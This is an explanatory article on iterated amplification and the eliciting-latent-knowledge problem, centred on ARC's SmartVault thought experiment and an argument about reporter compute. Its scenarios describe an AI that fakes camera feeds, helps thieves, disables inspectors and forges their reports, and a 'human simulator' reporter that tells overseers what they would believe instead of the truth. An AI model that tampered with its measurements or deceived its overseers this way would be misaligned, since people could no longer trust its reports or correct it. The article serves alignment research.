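# Iterated Distillation and Amplification and the Problem of the Under-Resourced Reporter

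## The vault, the predictor and the reporter

Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA), also called iterated amplification, is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to judge directly. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of an earlier AI system answer those, and a new system learns to give the combined answer with much less computation. The process then repeats with the new system. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of alignment in practice relies on people rating what a system does, and IDA is meant to improve the raters' understanding of what happened, because their ratings are only as good as that understanding.

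In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get a model to report what it knows, including facts that people cannot check. They called this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and they doubted that IDA would extend human understanding far enough to solve it without using too many resources. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works on the theory of alignment. Most of their argument uses an imaginary example of a vault with a diamond in it.

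### A vault that nobody can run by hand

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators (devices that move, lock or block things on command). Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI system controls them.

The core of that system is the predictor, a trained model that takes in the camera feed so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People watch and rate forecast videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks the one whose forecast that model rates highest. Some sequences are simple enough for anyone to follow. Many are far too complicated, but people can still check whether the video shows the diamond on its pedestal.

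The ratings are based on the video, but the owner cares about the diamond. Suppose that under one plan the diamond stays in the vault, and under another a thief steals it while the camera still shows a diamond. Both plans get the same rating. If faking the video is easier than stopping the thief, the search will tend to find a plan that fakes the video.

In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens, the human observer approves, and training pushes the vault's AI towards helping thieves do this. The AI might easily be able to stop the thief, but training never rewarded it for stopping thieves, only for videos that people liked. In the LessWrong post *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, the vault's own mechanical arm holds a photograph of the room in front of the camera.

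Christiano and colleagues think adding cameras and other sensors is sensible, but they don't rely on it. A capable enough system might fake all the readings, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect a diamond from the vault's own security system is already in a bad position. Sending someone to inspect the vault has the same problem, since in the worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

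### What the predictor may know

A robber could slide a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, then carry the real diamond away. If the screen rips some time later, a predictor that forecasts the video correctly, including the rip, must represent the screen somewhere in its computation. Much the same is true without a rip, because the predictor still has to work out that the picture will stay still whatever happens in the room behind it. The predictor "knows" of the tampering in the sense that it uses this information to improve the forecast, even though the information never appears in the output.

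Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of knowledge, so they work with informal signs. Some feature of the model's computation should track the fact reliably, and this tracking should improve the model's predictions. The question should concern something plain in the outside world, with effects that people roughly understand. They also keep to clear cases, counting a quick swap of the diamond for a fake as theft but setting aside puzzles such as the replacement of its atoms one at a time over many years. In the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, Cotra added that the method of theft may be wholly beyond human understanding, as long as people can understand that the diamond is gone.

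### Adding a reporter

If the information is already inside the predictor, one might train something to read it out. ARC pictures the predictor as working in two stages: it figures out what is going on, and then it turns the result into a video. A neural network can have more than one output section, or "head", attached to the same body. The reporter is a second head. It shares all of the figuring-out and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" An honest "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody could follow how the theft worked. (The two tidy stages are a caricature, as the authors admit; a real network need not divide this way.)

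Training the reporter requires examples with correct answers, and people can supply those only for situations they understand. The first idea is therefore to let a weak AI run the vault for a while. People can understand its plans and its crude tampering with sensors, so they can label these cases correctly. The reporter learns to reproduce the labels, and the owner then uses it on the strong AI's plans. This might work because the predictor already models the room, and translating that model into words may be the most natural way to get the answers right.

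To show how it might fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person each model the world with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. Inference means calculating the probabilities of the other variables from the values one has observed. A person's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net may have no such variable, and might instead have one for every point in space, recording what is there.

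Training could produce either of two different reporters. One, which ARC calls the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space and answers with whichever of the person's options covers that spot. The other, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the observed and predicted video to work out what a person would believe after watching, and gives that as its answer.

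In the theft behind the screen, the predictor represents the pedestal as empty and the diamond as moving away in a pack. The direct translator reads this from the predictor and answers that the diamond is not in the room. The human simulator starts from a video of a diamond sitting still and a list of actions that would mean nothing to a person. A person would conclude from these that all is well, so the human simulator answers that the diamond is in the room.

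| Situation | Where the diamond is | What a person concludes | Direct translator: "Is it in the room?" | Human simulator: "Is it in the room?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault locks and the robber gives up | On the pedestal | It is safe | Yes | Yes |
| The robber tapes a crooked photo over the lens and takes the diamond | In the robber's pack | It is gone | No | No |
| The robber puts up a flawless screen and takes the diamond | In the robber's pack | It is safe | No | Yes |

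The training set can include only the locked vault and the crooked photo, because people can confirm the label only in those cases. It therefore leaves out the flawless screen, which is the case that matters.

Let z stand for the predictor's internal picture of the situation, v for the video and a for the actions. The direct translator's answer is some function T(z). The human simulator's answer is H(v, a), what a person would conclude from v and a. The label on each training example is also what a person concluded, so it equals H(v, a). On every example where the person is right, T(z) = H(v, a). Gradient descent trains the network by adjusting it step by step to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. On these examples the two reporters have the same loss, and adding a million more of the same kind keeps their losses equal.

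Mistakes in the labels would favor the human simulator. If the training set includes even one flawless-looking screen wrongly labeled "safe", the human simulator reproduces the error, while the direct translator is penalized for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside because the problem remains without them. They object that nothing in the training strategy determines which reporter gradient descent will find, though they don't predict that it would be the human simulator.

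*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) recreates the vault in short Python programs, as a list that starts out holding a Diamond object. Some lines of code act as a protector and others as a robber, and three printed checks serve as the sensors: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains, and earlier lines have rewritten the other two checks so that they come out positive anyway. A model fine-tuned on easy programs, where the checks always match the truth, might learn to tell whether the diamond is there, or it might equally learn to tell whether all three checks will come out positive. The researchers wrote the tampering by hand, so the programs illustrate this ambiguity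 but don't show how often a trained system would exploit it.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of terms to distinguish a language model that reports what it represents internally from one that reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. It cites earlier findings that signals inside a language model can predict whether a claim it generates is true, even when the text is misleading. These findings support the idea of latent knowledge, but a signal about a single claim is much simpler than a predictor's representation of an incomprehensible theft.

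### Builder and breaker

ARC uses a kind of game to test ideas for training a reporter. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that strategy produces a bad reporter. The builder may argue that the breaker's world is inconsistent or implausible. If that fails, the builder has to propose a new strategy. The weak-AI strategy was the builder's first proposal, and the human simulator was the breaker's reply.

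In the next round, the builder has a person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and stages a theft that exploits number 9. An observer checking for tampering thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and believes the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives wrong answers in training, and its loss goes up.

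The breaker responds with a better human simulator, which reasons as thoroughly as it can within the human picture of the world and so checks for number 9 along with the rest. It catches anything a human operator could devise, at least when the predictor has caught it too, and it again does as well as the direct translator on the training examples. But if the strong AI corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human knows about, this reporter will say that the diamond is safe. The builder's natural next move is to improve people's understanding with the help of AI assistants, using IDA.

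For a counterexample to count, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. The breaker does not have to show that the failure is likely. Christiano explained why earlier, in *My research methodology*. He wanted training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story of disaster, whatever neural networks turn out to learn, and he put the chance of finding one at 25 to 50 percent. Christiano and colleagues also worry that a method that works on AI of human ability might break down soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it.

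One can object that no real network will reason by inference in a neat Bayes net. ARC replies that a real network will probably do something similar some of the time, and that it would be odd for a method to handle the messy case but fail on the simple one. That seems a reasonable way to choose research problems. It also means a strategy that loses the game may still work in practice, which affects how strongly ARC's objection counts against IDA. ARC has since turned to estimating, from a network's internal structure, how often it would fail catastrophically.

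### The price of an honest answer

To win the game, the builder needs more than an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues compare every proposal with an unaligned benchmark, the system that ordinary training would produce with no safety measures. In the vault example, the benchmark is the planning system without a reporter. A solution to ELK must train with a similar amount of compute (the total computing work), run in similar time, and do the original job about as well. When asked a question, it must also not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

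A proposal is competitive if it needs only a little more compute than training the benchmark. If the benchmark takes 100 units, a reporter that adds 5 would qualify, but one that adds 300 would not, however truthful it was. Ideally, the extra compute would also grow more slowly than the benchmark's, so that it became a smaller share of the total as systems got larger. In *My research methodology*, Christiano notes that it matters a great deal whether an aligned system needs 1.01 or 101 times as much compute, and that only experiments can determine the figure.

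The condition is needed because people have a motive to build an unsafe system if it is cheaper than the safe one. Christiano therefore rules out a method if there is a plausible story in which it is uncompetitive, just as he would if the story ended in deception.

The disagreement over IDA is about this condition. Even assuming that IDA produces honest assistants, Christiano and colleagues worry about an under-resourced reporter, one whose training used too little compute for its overseer (the person who supplies the labels, with AI help) to understand what the predictor understands. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* replies that a well-designed scheme would require enough compute for the reporter, or would use IDA to train the vault's AI itself.

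## How Iterated Distillation and Amplification works

A person who can consult a machine many times may be able to answer a question that neither could answer alone. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives the example of a person who has twenty seconds to work out whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The person has a question-answering system, but it replies "I don't know" to that question. The person then asks it how solubility is measured, how much salt will dissolve in a liter of water (360 grams), and how much sugar will (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The system had all the facts, but the person had to choose the questions and compare the answers.

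This process, called amplification, gives a better answer but is slower, because one question now takes three calls and some human thought. Distillation removes the delay by training a new model to give the improved answers directly.

### The algorithm

Let H be the person and Aₙ the model after n rounds. Amplify(H, Aₙ) is the combined system, in which H works on a question with as many copies of Aₙ as needed.

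1. Start with a model A₀ that the person trusts, such as one that imitates the person on easy questions.
2. Amplify it. H splits a harder question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of Aₙ, and combines the replies.
3. Distill the result. Collect many questions together with the answers from Amplify(H, Aₙ), and train a new model to give those answers in a single call: Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).
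4. Return to step 2 with Aₙ₊₁ in place of Aₙ.

In each round, the amplified system is the overseer, because its answers are the labels used to train the next model. The person in that system is the same in round ten as in round one, but has much more capable helpers.

The first model can be very weak. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with one that answers at random. Its replies are useless, so at first the person is effectively working alone, and the model learns to copy the simplest answers. The person can then use the model's answers to handle slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer these too. The person's job gradually changes from answering questions to coordinating copies of the model.

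*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) compares IDA to a recursive algorithm, which solves a problem by calling itself on smaller versions of that problem. Such an algorithm needs a base case, which it can solve directly, and a recursive step, which uses solutions to smaller problems to solve larger ones. In IDA, people supply the base case by answering the easiest questions, and the recursive step by showing how to split harder ones. The model generates the rest of its training data from its own answers. Evans and colleagues point out that this relies on the strong assumption that people can keep splitting every task into slightly easier tasks until they reach the base case.

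OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a large computer network. No one can follow everything that happens on such a network, but a person can divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, considering attacks on the routers, and considering how the two might interact. If the person keeps dividing, the pieces eventually become small enough to do unaided, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

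Step 3 leaves the training method open. The new model can learn to imitate the amplified system's answers, or it can be trained with reinforcement learning to give answers that the amplified system scores highly. The 2018 experiments used imitation, though Christiano and his co-authors expected many important applications to need reinforcement learning.

### What each round must preserve

Two things must hold in every round for the final model to be safe:

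- **Amplification preserves alignment.** If Aₙ is trying to do what the person wants, so is the combined system Amplify(H, Aₙ).
- **Distillation preserves alignment.** If the combined system is trying to do what the person wants, so is the model Aₙ₊₁ that learns from it.

If A₀ is aligned, the first property makes Amplify(H, A₀) aligned, the second makes A₁ aligned, and the same two steps repeat for every later model. "Aligned" here describes what a system is trying to do, so an aligned helper can still make mistakes. A failure in any one round breaks the chain, because the faulty model then helps to produce the labels for its successor. (Small errors may also build up over many rounds.)

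The case for the first property is that the person stays in charge of the work. H decides which subquestions to ask and how to interpret the replies, and each helper does a small job of a kind it already does acceptably. This seems plausible for the sugar question, but it is harder to judge when thousands of helpers contribute to an answer and no one reads more than a small part of the work.

Distillation has the same problem as the reporter in the vault, since a model that matches the overseer on every training question may still differ from it on other questions. One reader, commenting on Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), called safe distillation the hardest part of the approach. The reader thought that testing models on inputs chosen to make them fail, verifying their behavior, or making their workings more transparent might help, but doubted that a system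 built under such restrictions could compete with unrestricted ones.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

IDA resembles a method that had already worked very well in board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go from games against itself. For any position on the board, it computes p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of which player will win. It then runs 1,600 steps of tree search, using p and v to choose which moves and replies to explore, and plays the move that comes out best. Training adjusts p to predict the result of the search, and v to predict the winner. A better p makes the next search stronger, which provides a better target for training p.

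Researchers call this kind of training "expert iteration." The slow search is the expert, and a fast network learns to imitate it. In Christiano's comparison, the search is the amplification step and training p is the distillation step. IDA replaces the search with a person who consults copies of the model.

The rules of Go provide an outside reward. They settle who has won every finished game, even one between two players who move at random, so v always has a true result to learn from. IDA has no such check on whether, say, a plan for a city's buses is good. The standard is implicit in how the person splits the question and weighs the replies, which usually involves value judgments as well as facts. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage because nobody has to write down a formula for a good answer. Any formula simple enough to write down would probably be a rough stand-in for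 what people want, and a capable system trained to maximize it might do so in ways they would hate.

Because of the same concern, Christiano would not simply copy AlphaGo Zero's search. He thought using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He had more hope for letting a model "think longer", because extra thought might make it both smarter and better aligned if it was close enough to aligned at the start.

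Iterated amplification has no outside reward to correct it if it drifts. When a reader raised this in the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable. He said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

### What the rounds cost

Iterated Distillation and Amplification alternates the two steps because repeated amplification alone would take too much computation. Suppose a person has to add sixteen numbers with a helper that can only read a single number or add two numbers together. The person splits the list in half, then splits each half, and so on until every list holds one number. This takes one call for the list of sixteen numbers, two for the lists of eight, four for the lists of four, eight for the lists of two and sixteen for the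 single numbers, for a total of 31. Sixteen numbers need four rounds of halving, so the tree of calls has depth 4. A tree of depth d needs 2^(d+1) − 1 calls, so each extra level roughly doubles the number of calls.

With distillation, the first round trains the helper to add lists of two numbers, the second lists of four, and the third lists of eight. The helper can then add eight numbers in one call, so producing a label for a list of sixteen takes three operations, two sub-calls and one step to combine their results. Producing a label for a list of a million also takes three operations if the helper has already learned to add lists of half a million.

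The table assumes that each level needs 10,000 labeled examples.

| Numbers to add | Depth | Full tree: one question | Full tree: 10,000 questions | With distillation: 10,000 labels at every level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 31 | 310,000 | 120,000 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 2,047 | about 20 million | 300,000 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 2,097,151 | about 21 billion | 600,000 |

Distillation reduces the number of calls only modestly for sixteen numbers, but for a million numbers it takes about 1/35,000 as many calls as the full tree. Each label takes three operations, however deep the problem is. The number of levels grows with depth, so the total computation for labels and training grows in proportion to depth, while the computation for the full tree grows exponentially. Once trained, the model answers in one call at any depth.

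The table leaves out some of the compute required. One call on a million numbers takes more compute than one call on sixteen, if only because the input is longer, and a harder task may need a larger network or more examples. Training a new model from scratch in every round would also add compute, though less if the early models were small. If each model took half as much compute to train as the next, all the earlier ones together would take less than the last. Training a single model throughout, as the 2018 experiments did, avoids most of this extra compute.

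IDA's biggest assumption is that one call to the model can replace the whole tree. Evans and colleagues use multiplication to show how this can fail. A person can show a model how to split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and how to keep splitting until only single digits and multiples of ten remain. But a small, simple neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single call, even when trained on correct answers, and IDA makes this harder because the network learns from its own answers. They write that, more generally, no model can be expected to compress every exponentially large tree into one call.

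AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, is their more hopeful example. Its network compresses an exponentially large tree of possible games. The network plays very well, though not perfectly, and it plays better when search assists it during a match. IDA could likewise keep the slower amplified system for questions on which the distilled model is unreliable. This would protect quality, but each of those questions would take more than one call to answer.

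### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested whether training would stay stable when the labels came from the model's own changing answers and no outside reward corrected them. They chose five small computer science problems, each with a known solution method that they treated as unknown. A short program stood in for the person. It could split a question and combine the replies, but had no access to the whole problem.

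| Task at full size | How the program splits it | Calls to the program in training |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering: where does an item end up after k repeats of one shuffle of 64 items? | Ask where it is after half the repeats, then ask again from there (with one extra shuffle if k is odd) | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments: what is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions? | Look up its definition, then ask for the values of the two variables in it | 6,000 |
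| Union find: what label does a given point's group carry, among 64 points? | Ask for a point on the way to the labeled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Wildcard search: what do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Put 0 in the first open place, then 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path: how many steps separate two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Ask for the first point on the way, then for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

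Wildcard search is another form of the sixteen-number sum. The pattern `0**1**` leaves four of six binary digits open, so sixteen strings match it. Setting the first open digit to 0 or 1 splits them into two groups of eight.

The model, which the paper calls X, was a Transformer, the type of neural network that language models also use. One part read the facts of a problem, such as all the links in a network, and another part answered questions about them. Reading the facts took most of the computation, so the researchers asked many questions about each set, which made training about ten times as fast. They trained a separate model for each task. Problems started at size 8 and grew towards 64, becoming harder whenever X matched at least 85 percent of its labels.

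Four processes ran at the same time:

1. The program H answered sampled questions with help from X, and the researchers recorded each subquestion it asked and each final answer it gave.
2. A second model, H′, learned from these records to imitate H.
3. H′ took over H's role and worked with X to answer many more questions.
4. X learned to give the resulting answers directly.

H′ matters because a real person could not take part in every training example. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine replies, which is much simpler than solving the problem. It has to keep learning throughout training because the replies it combines change as X improves.

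For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on the true answers. IDA solved all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown. It also needed about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X had to produce the labels first. Each label took three to ten calls to both models, and X trained on it about ten times, so making a label took about as long as learning from it.

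Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while IDA needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task. This saving had no practical value in these experiments, because a computer could produce correct answers with almost no effort, but it would matter a great deal if each answer had to come from an expert. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations, but thought that learning to split a task would usually take far fewer resources than learning to do it.

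X was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, and at each depth the amplified system was slightly less accurate than X was one level below. These losses stayed small enough for the simple answers to support the harder ones. It helped that H could ask certain basic questions, such as whether a link joins two points, and always get the correct answer immediately. It also helped that H could return a question mark instead of an answer when replies contradicted each other or were inconclusive.

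So the experiments did have some ground truth, at the bottom of the tree. There had been real doubt about whether IDA could be stable without a reward for the final answer, and the experiments are good evidence that it can be when the basic facts are reliable and someone already knows a correct way to split the problem.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about the tasks IDA is meant for. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, using a program to split shortest-path problems gives no evidence about whether people can split interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn the messier ways they would do it. The researchers also had a ready-made set of questions that covered every subquestion H might ask. For a real task, someone would have to construct that set, and the choice of questions would affect what the model learned well.

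The experiments also did not test the two alignment properties. An answer to a shortest-path problem is either right or wrong, and the experiments gave X no opportunity to produce one that only looked right to a person. OpenAI said the work was at a very early stage and planned to use human participants later. In mid-2019, Evans and colleagues did not know of any other paper that had implemented IDA, or of any published research on applying it to natural-language tasks.

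### Why it might exceed human ability

Christiano's argument for going beyond human ability starts from the requirement that a person with several copies of the model do better than one copy alone, by any margin. If ten copies together do only 10 percent better, their answers are still worth learning from, and the next round starts from a higher level. The division of labor can be very wasteful, since distillation will remove the waste.

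His main evidence is that organisations often outperform individuals, and he thinks copies of a model should be easier to organise than people. They can work one after another when a task can't be split into parallel parts. They also have no careers or office politics to manage, at least if training has given each copy no aim other than answering its question.

The longest example in *Supervising strong learners* is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. A model could imitate human judgments of the designs, but these might be poor. It could instead learn from how such systems turn out, but each result would take about ten years. With IDA, a person would ask separate questions about usefulness, cost and risk. The question about usefulness would lead to others about capacity, waiting times and the people each design serves badly. Someone still has to weigh shorter waits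 against higher fares, and the hope is that the model learns to make such judgments as it learns the rest of the task.

After many rounds, the model's answer should approximate the work of an exponentially large team of copies of the person. If each person can consult two others, twenty levels make a team of about two million, the same as the last full tree in the table. No one could run such a team in practice, but the distilled model might reach many of the same conclusions. It may also find a more direct method than the team's, one that treats the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this important because working in separate pieces is often inefficient.

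But some things may be out of reach for any such team. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano imagines that each copy of the person works for one day, has never learned calculus, and must help write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps no copy could understand the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread over many copies, which would have to explain the theory correctly together even though none of them understood it. Christiano thought this sounded like a hard problem. He used the word "obstruction" for a boundary that amplification cannot cross. However much help a system below the boundary gets, it never becomes as good as any system above it.

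The example of a company of human experts doesn't show whether the approach can work, because its members can spend years learning a subject before they work together. In 2017 Christiano estimated a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" that the general approach would eventually train safe systems as capable as the best ones trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

### How it might stay affordable

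A finished IDA model is a trained network like any other, so running it should take about as much computation as running an ordinary model of the same size. IDA requires extra resources during training, namely the person's time and the helpers' computation.

Human effort can be a small share of the total because another model can learn to stand in for the person, as H′ did for H. Christiano had used a similar idea in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which he, Leike and colleagues trained systems to play Atari video games and control simulated robots from human choices between pairs of short clips. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of a non-expert's feedback was enough for most of the tasks. People could easily judge those clips, so the result leaves open whether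 a little human judgment is also enough when the judgment itself needs a team of helpers.

The computation needed for training depends on how often training calls on the overseer and how much computation each call takes. In the 2018 experiments, each label took up to ten calls to each model and was used for about ten training passes, so labeling roughly doubled the total computation. An overseer that needs much more computation could still be practical if training used it less often. Suppose each judgment takes as much computation as 500 runs of the model, but the system needs only one judgment for every 5,000 runs because a learned reward supplies the rest. The overseer then adds 10 percent to the computation used to run the model during training. If each judgment took as much computation as a million runs, at the same rate, the overseer would use 200 times as much computation as those runs.

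## The case that an IDA-trained reporter will fall behind

The resources an overseer needs depend partly on how much it has to understand. In the vault, it has to understand whatever the predictor has learned about locks, cameras and thieves, which may include things no person has ever known. Christiano and colleagues argue that IDA may be unable to provide this understanding with only a small addition to the resources used to train the predictor, even if IDA works as intended.

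### What ARC assumes in IDA's favor

At this point in the builder-breaker game, the reporter reasons as well as it can within the human picture of the world, but misses an attack based on unknown transistor physics. The builder next proposes improving the human picture. People already do this by reading books, going to school, weighing arguments and running experiments, all of which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". An AI that learns extremely quickly could outpace ordinary science, so the builder has AI assistants do most of the work, faster and on a larger scale.

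The assistants might themselves be misaligned, and IDA is one of several proposals for preventing that. Two others are debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and recursive reward modeling, in which people evaluate each new system with help from earlier ones. Both loosely resemble IDA because they split a task, or its evaluation, into pieces that people can judge.

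Christiano and colleagues think these proposals have many potential problems and may never yield a safe way to train such assistants. For the sake of argument, though, they assume the best case, in which IDA trains assistants that are good at science and describe their results as honestly as they can, given their abilities and the time and resources available. In effect, both alignment properties hold in every round and no assistant gets a false claim past the person it works for, but compute is still limited.

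After spending some time looking for obstacles to debate and amplification, Christiano came to think that the most severe ones arise even when the assistants are honest. The argument therefore applies even to a version of IDA with no safety problems.

### From the assistants' discoveries to the reporter's labels

Suppose the assistants study the camera and find that a certain pattern of electrical activity corrupts its memory. They explain this to the human operator in steps small enough to follow. The operator then uses the effect to stage a theft in which the diamond disappears while the video shows it sitting still. An observer who studied the video and the list of actions would see nothing wrong, but the operator can label the example correctly because they planned the theft.

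The reporter from the previous round gets this example wrong. It can check for every software flaw people could think of, but it reasons from the original human picture, in which memory chips don't fail like this, so it answers that the diamond is in the room and its loss goes up. The direct translator finds an empty pedestal in the predictor's representation, and its answer matches the label.

The table shows how four reporters would answer "Is the diamond in the room?" after four different thefts. The diamond is gone every time, so "No" is always the correct answer.

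| Method of hiding the theft | Who can label it | Simulator of an unaided observer | Best reasoning in the original human picture | Best reasoning in the improved human picture | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crooked photo over the lens | Anyone who watches the video | No | No | No | No |
| Camera software flaw number 9 | The operator who chose it | Yes | No | No | No |
| A transistor effect that the assistants discovered | The operator, with the assistants' help | Yes | Yes | No | No |
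| A physical effect that the assistants never discovered | Nobody | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

As the assistants discover more, people can label more kinds of theft. If the assistants discovered everything the predictor knows, the bottom row would be empty. A reporter that only simulated a fully informed human would then be harmless, because that human would believe the truth.

Christiano and colleagues leave most details of this procedure open. The assistants might train alongside the predictor, helping people understand the world while gradient descent builds the predictor's understanding. In practice, the procedure might also produce an aligned AI that could operate the vault in place of the human. Christiano and colleagues believe their counterexample applies to all these variants.

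### Why gradient descent might be cheaper than science

The breaker replies that gradient descent is more efficient than science. Gradient descent keeps changes to the predictor that improve its forecasts, whether or not anyone understands them. Science, even when assistants speed it up, improves people's picture of the world through changes they understand. The steps of the two processes don't correspond, so Christiano and colleagues see no particular reason to expect both to acquire the same knowledge with the same effort.

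*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges that, for any given kind of knowledge, either gradient descent or science might need less compute. But the overseer can fall behind if even some of the predictor's important knowledge takes little compute to acquire through gradient descent and a lot through science. The report describes it as plausible that training assistants able to teach people everything the vault's AI knows would take much more compute than training the vault's AI did.

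Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and DeepMind's AlphaFold is a neural network that predicts the shape from the chain. They compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold with a model that can explain, step by step, why a particular protein folds the way it does. They find it very plausible that the explaining model would take significantly more resources to train. One likely reason is that researchers can score a predicted shape against a measured one, so gradient descent can train the predictor directly on those scores. Researchers have no comparable collection of correct explanations, so an IDA-trained explainer would have to build each explanation out of steps that a person could judge.

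They also imagine a future in which training large networks is the best way to do biology. Biologists would know that the networks predicted well, but might understand nothing else about them. That could be good enough for biology, where later experiments can test the predictions. The vault's owner is worse off, because even perfect predictions of the video don't show whether the video is genuine.

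The protein comparison is an intuition that no figures support. It also compares a forecast with a full explanation, though the owner wants only a yes or no about the diamond. But the overseer in this scheme can reliably reach that answer only by understanding what happened, so even a yes or no may require the kind of knowledge that is harder to acquire.

The transistor attack may give the wrong idea of where the gap would appear, because Christiano and colleagues worry far more about messy knowledge than about new fundamental physics. They would consider a predictor that thought in terms of new physics an unusually good candidate for a case where science beats gradient descent, because people could trace how the new structures make up the old ones. Inside a large language model, by contrast, they see some computations they can recognize and many they can't, and they think some of its reasoning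 may have no short explanation. A small human example might be an experienced nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse. It may rest on thousands of past cases, and the nurse may have no shorter way to justify it than going through them.

### How cheap the assistants would have to be

Let C be the compute that trains the predictor, and let S be the extra compute it takes to bring people and their assistants to the same knowledge. If a competitive solution may add only a fraction ε to the cost of the predictor, the overseer can keep up only when

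S ≤ εC.

In the earlier example, the benchmark took 100 units and a reporter that added 5 was acceptable, so ε is 0.05. ARC's counterexample describes a world in which S is much larger than C, perhaps 300 units. But the overseer would fall behind even if S were 100, with science exactly as efficient as gradient descent, because the total would be 200 units and the limit is 105.

The claim that "gradient descent is more efficient than science" is therefore stronger than the argument needs. To stay within this limit, the assistants would have to bring people up to date using no more than a twentieth of the predictor's compute. They might manage it by reusing much of the predictor's computation, since S counts only what they add. If the extra compute must also shrink as a share of the total for larger systems, as Christiano and colleagues would ideally like, the permitted share would be smallest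 for the most powerful predictors.

### A reporter that passes every check

Once the budget runs out, the human picture stops improving. The breaker's new bad reporter reasons as well as it can within the best human-understandable picture reachable on that budget. It detects every theft that the operator and the assistants can devise, at least when the predictor has detected it too. As far as the operator and the assistants can tell, it answers every training question correctly.

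More checks of the same kind wouldn't expose it, because the people and assistants who design them rely on the same picture. To separate this reporter from the direct translator, they would need a correctly labeled theft that used something outside their picture, and they have no way to produce one on purpose. As in the earlier rounds, the two reporters have the same loss, and nothing in the training strategy rules out the bad one.

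Suppose the strong AI finds an attack that uses physics humans don't know. The bad reporter answers that the diamond is in the room, even though it learned from an operator who always knew what had happened. Christiano and colleagues explain the same behavior in the previous round's reporter, which in effect predicts what a human operator would say. No operator could have designed an attack that depends on unknown physics, so an operator who carried it out must have hit on it by chance. Like the observer, that operator would have said the diamond was safe and been surprised to learn it was gone.

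They admit that such extreme luck isn't the most likely explanation if the reporter has realistic doubts about its own picture. But the reporter would never have seen anything so improbable in training, so it might well generalize this way. The more likely explanation could also be worse news, for example that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions.

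Even a small gap in human understanding can be enough for the reporter to fail, because the vault's AI searches through many plans. If the owner rejects every plan for which the reporter answers "no", the search can no longer use the transistor effect that the assistants discovered, but it can still use an effect they missed. A reporter whose overseer understood 99 percent of the predictor's knowledge could fail on exactly the plans that the search selects.

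This reporter is under-resourced, but enlarging its network wouldn't help. A larger network trained on the same labels might only reason better within the same incomplete understanding.

### Could assisted people learn whatever gradient descent can?

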